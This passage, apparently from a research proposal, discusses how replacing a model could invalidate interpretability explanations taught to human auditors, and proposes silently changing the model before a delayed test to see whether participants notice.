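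Finally, the company may replace its model before the results are out. The findings on whether people can follow a two-part explanation and apply it to a new file would still hold, because they depend on the people and the text, which a new model doesn't change. The researchers would only have to check that the new model still has the circuit, which takes experiments on the model but no participants.

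If the circuit is gone or works differently, though, a once-faithful explanation is now false, and the auditors who learned it are in the same position as the placebo group. They may also be slow to notice. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, language models that read explanations became worse at spotting forecasts based on unusual and unreliable inputs. The auditor study could test whether people have the same weakness by changing the model before the delayed test without telling participants, then counting how many report that the explanation no longer fits.
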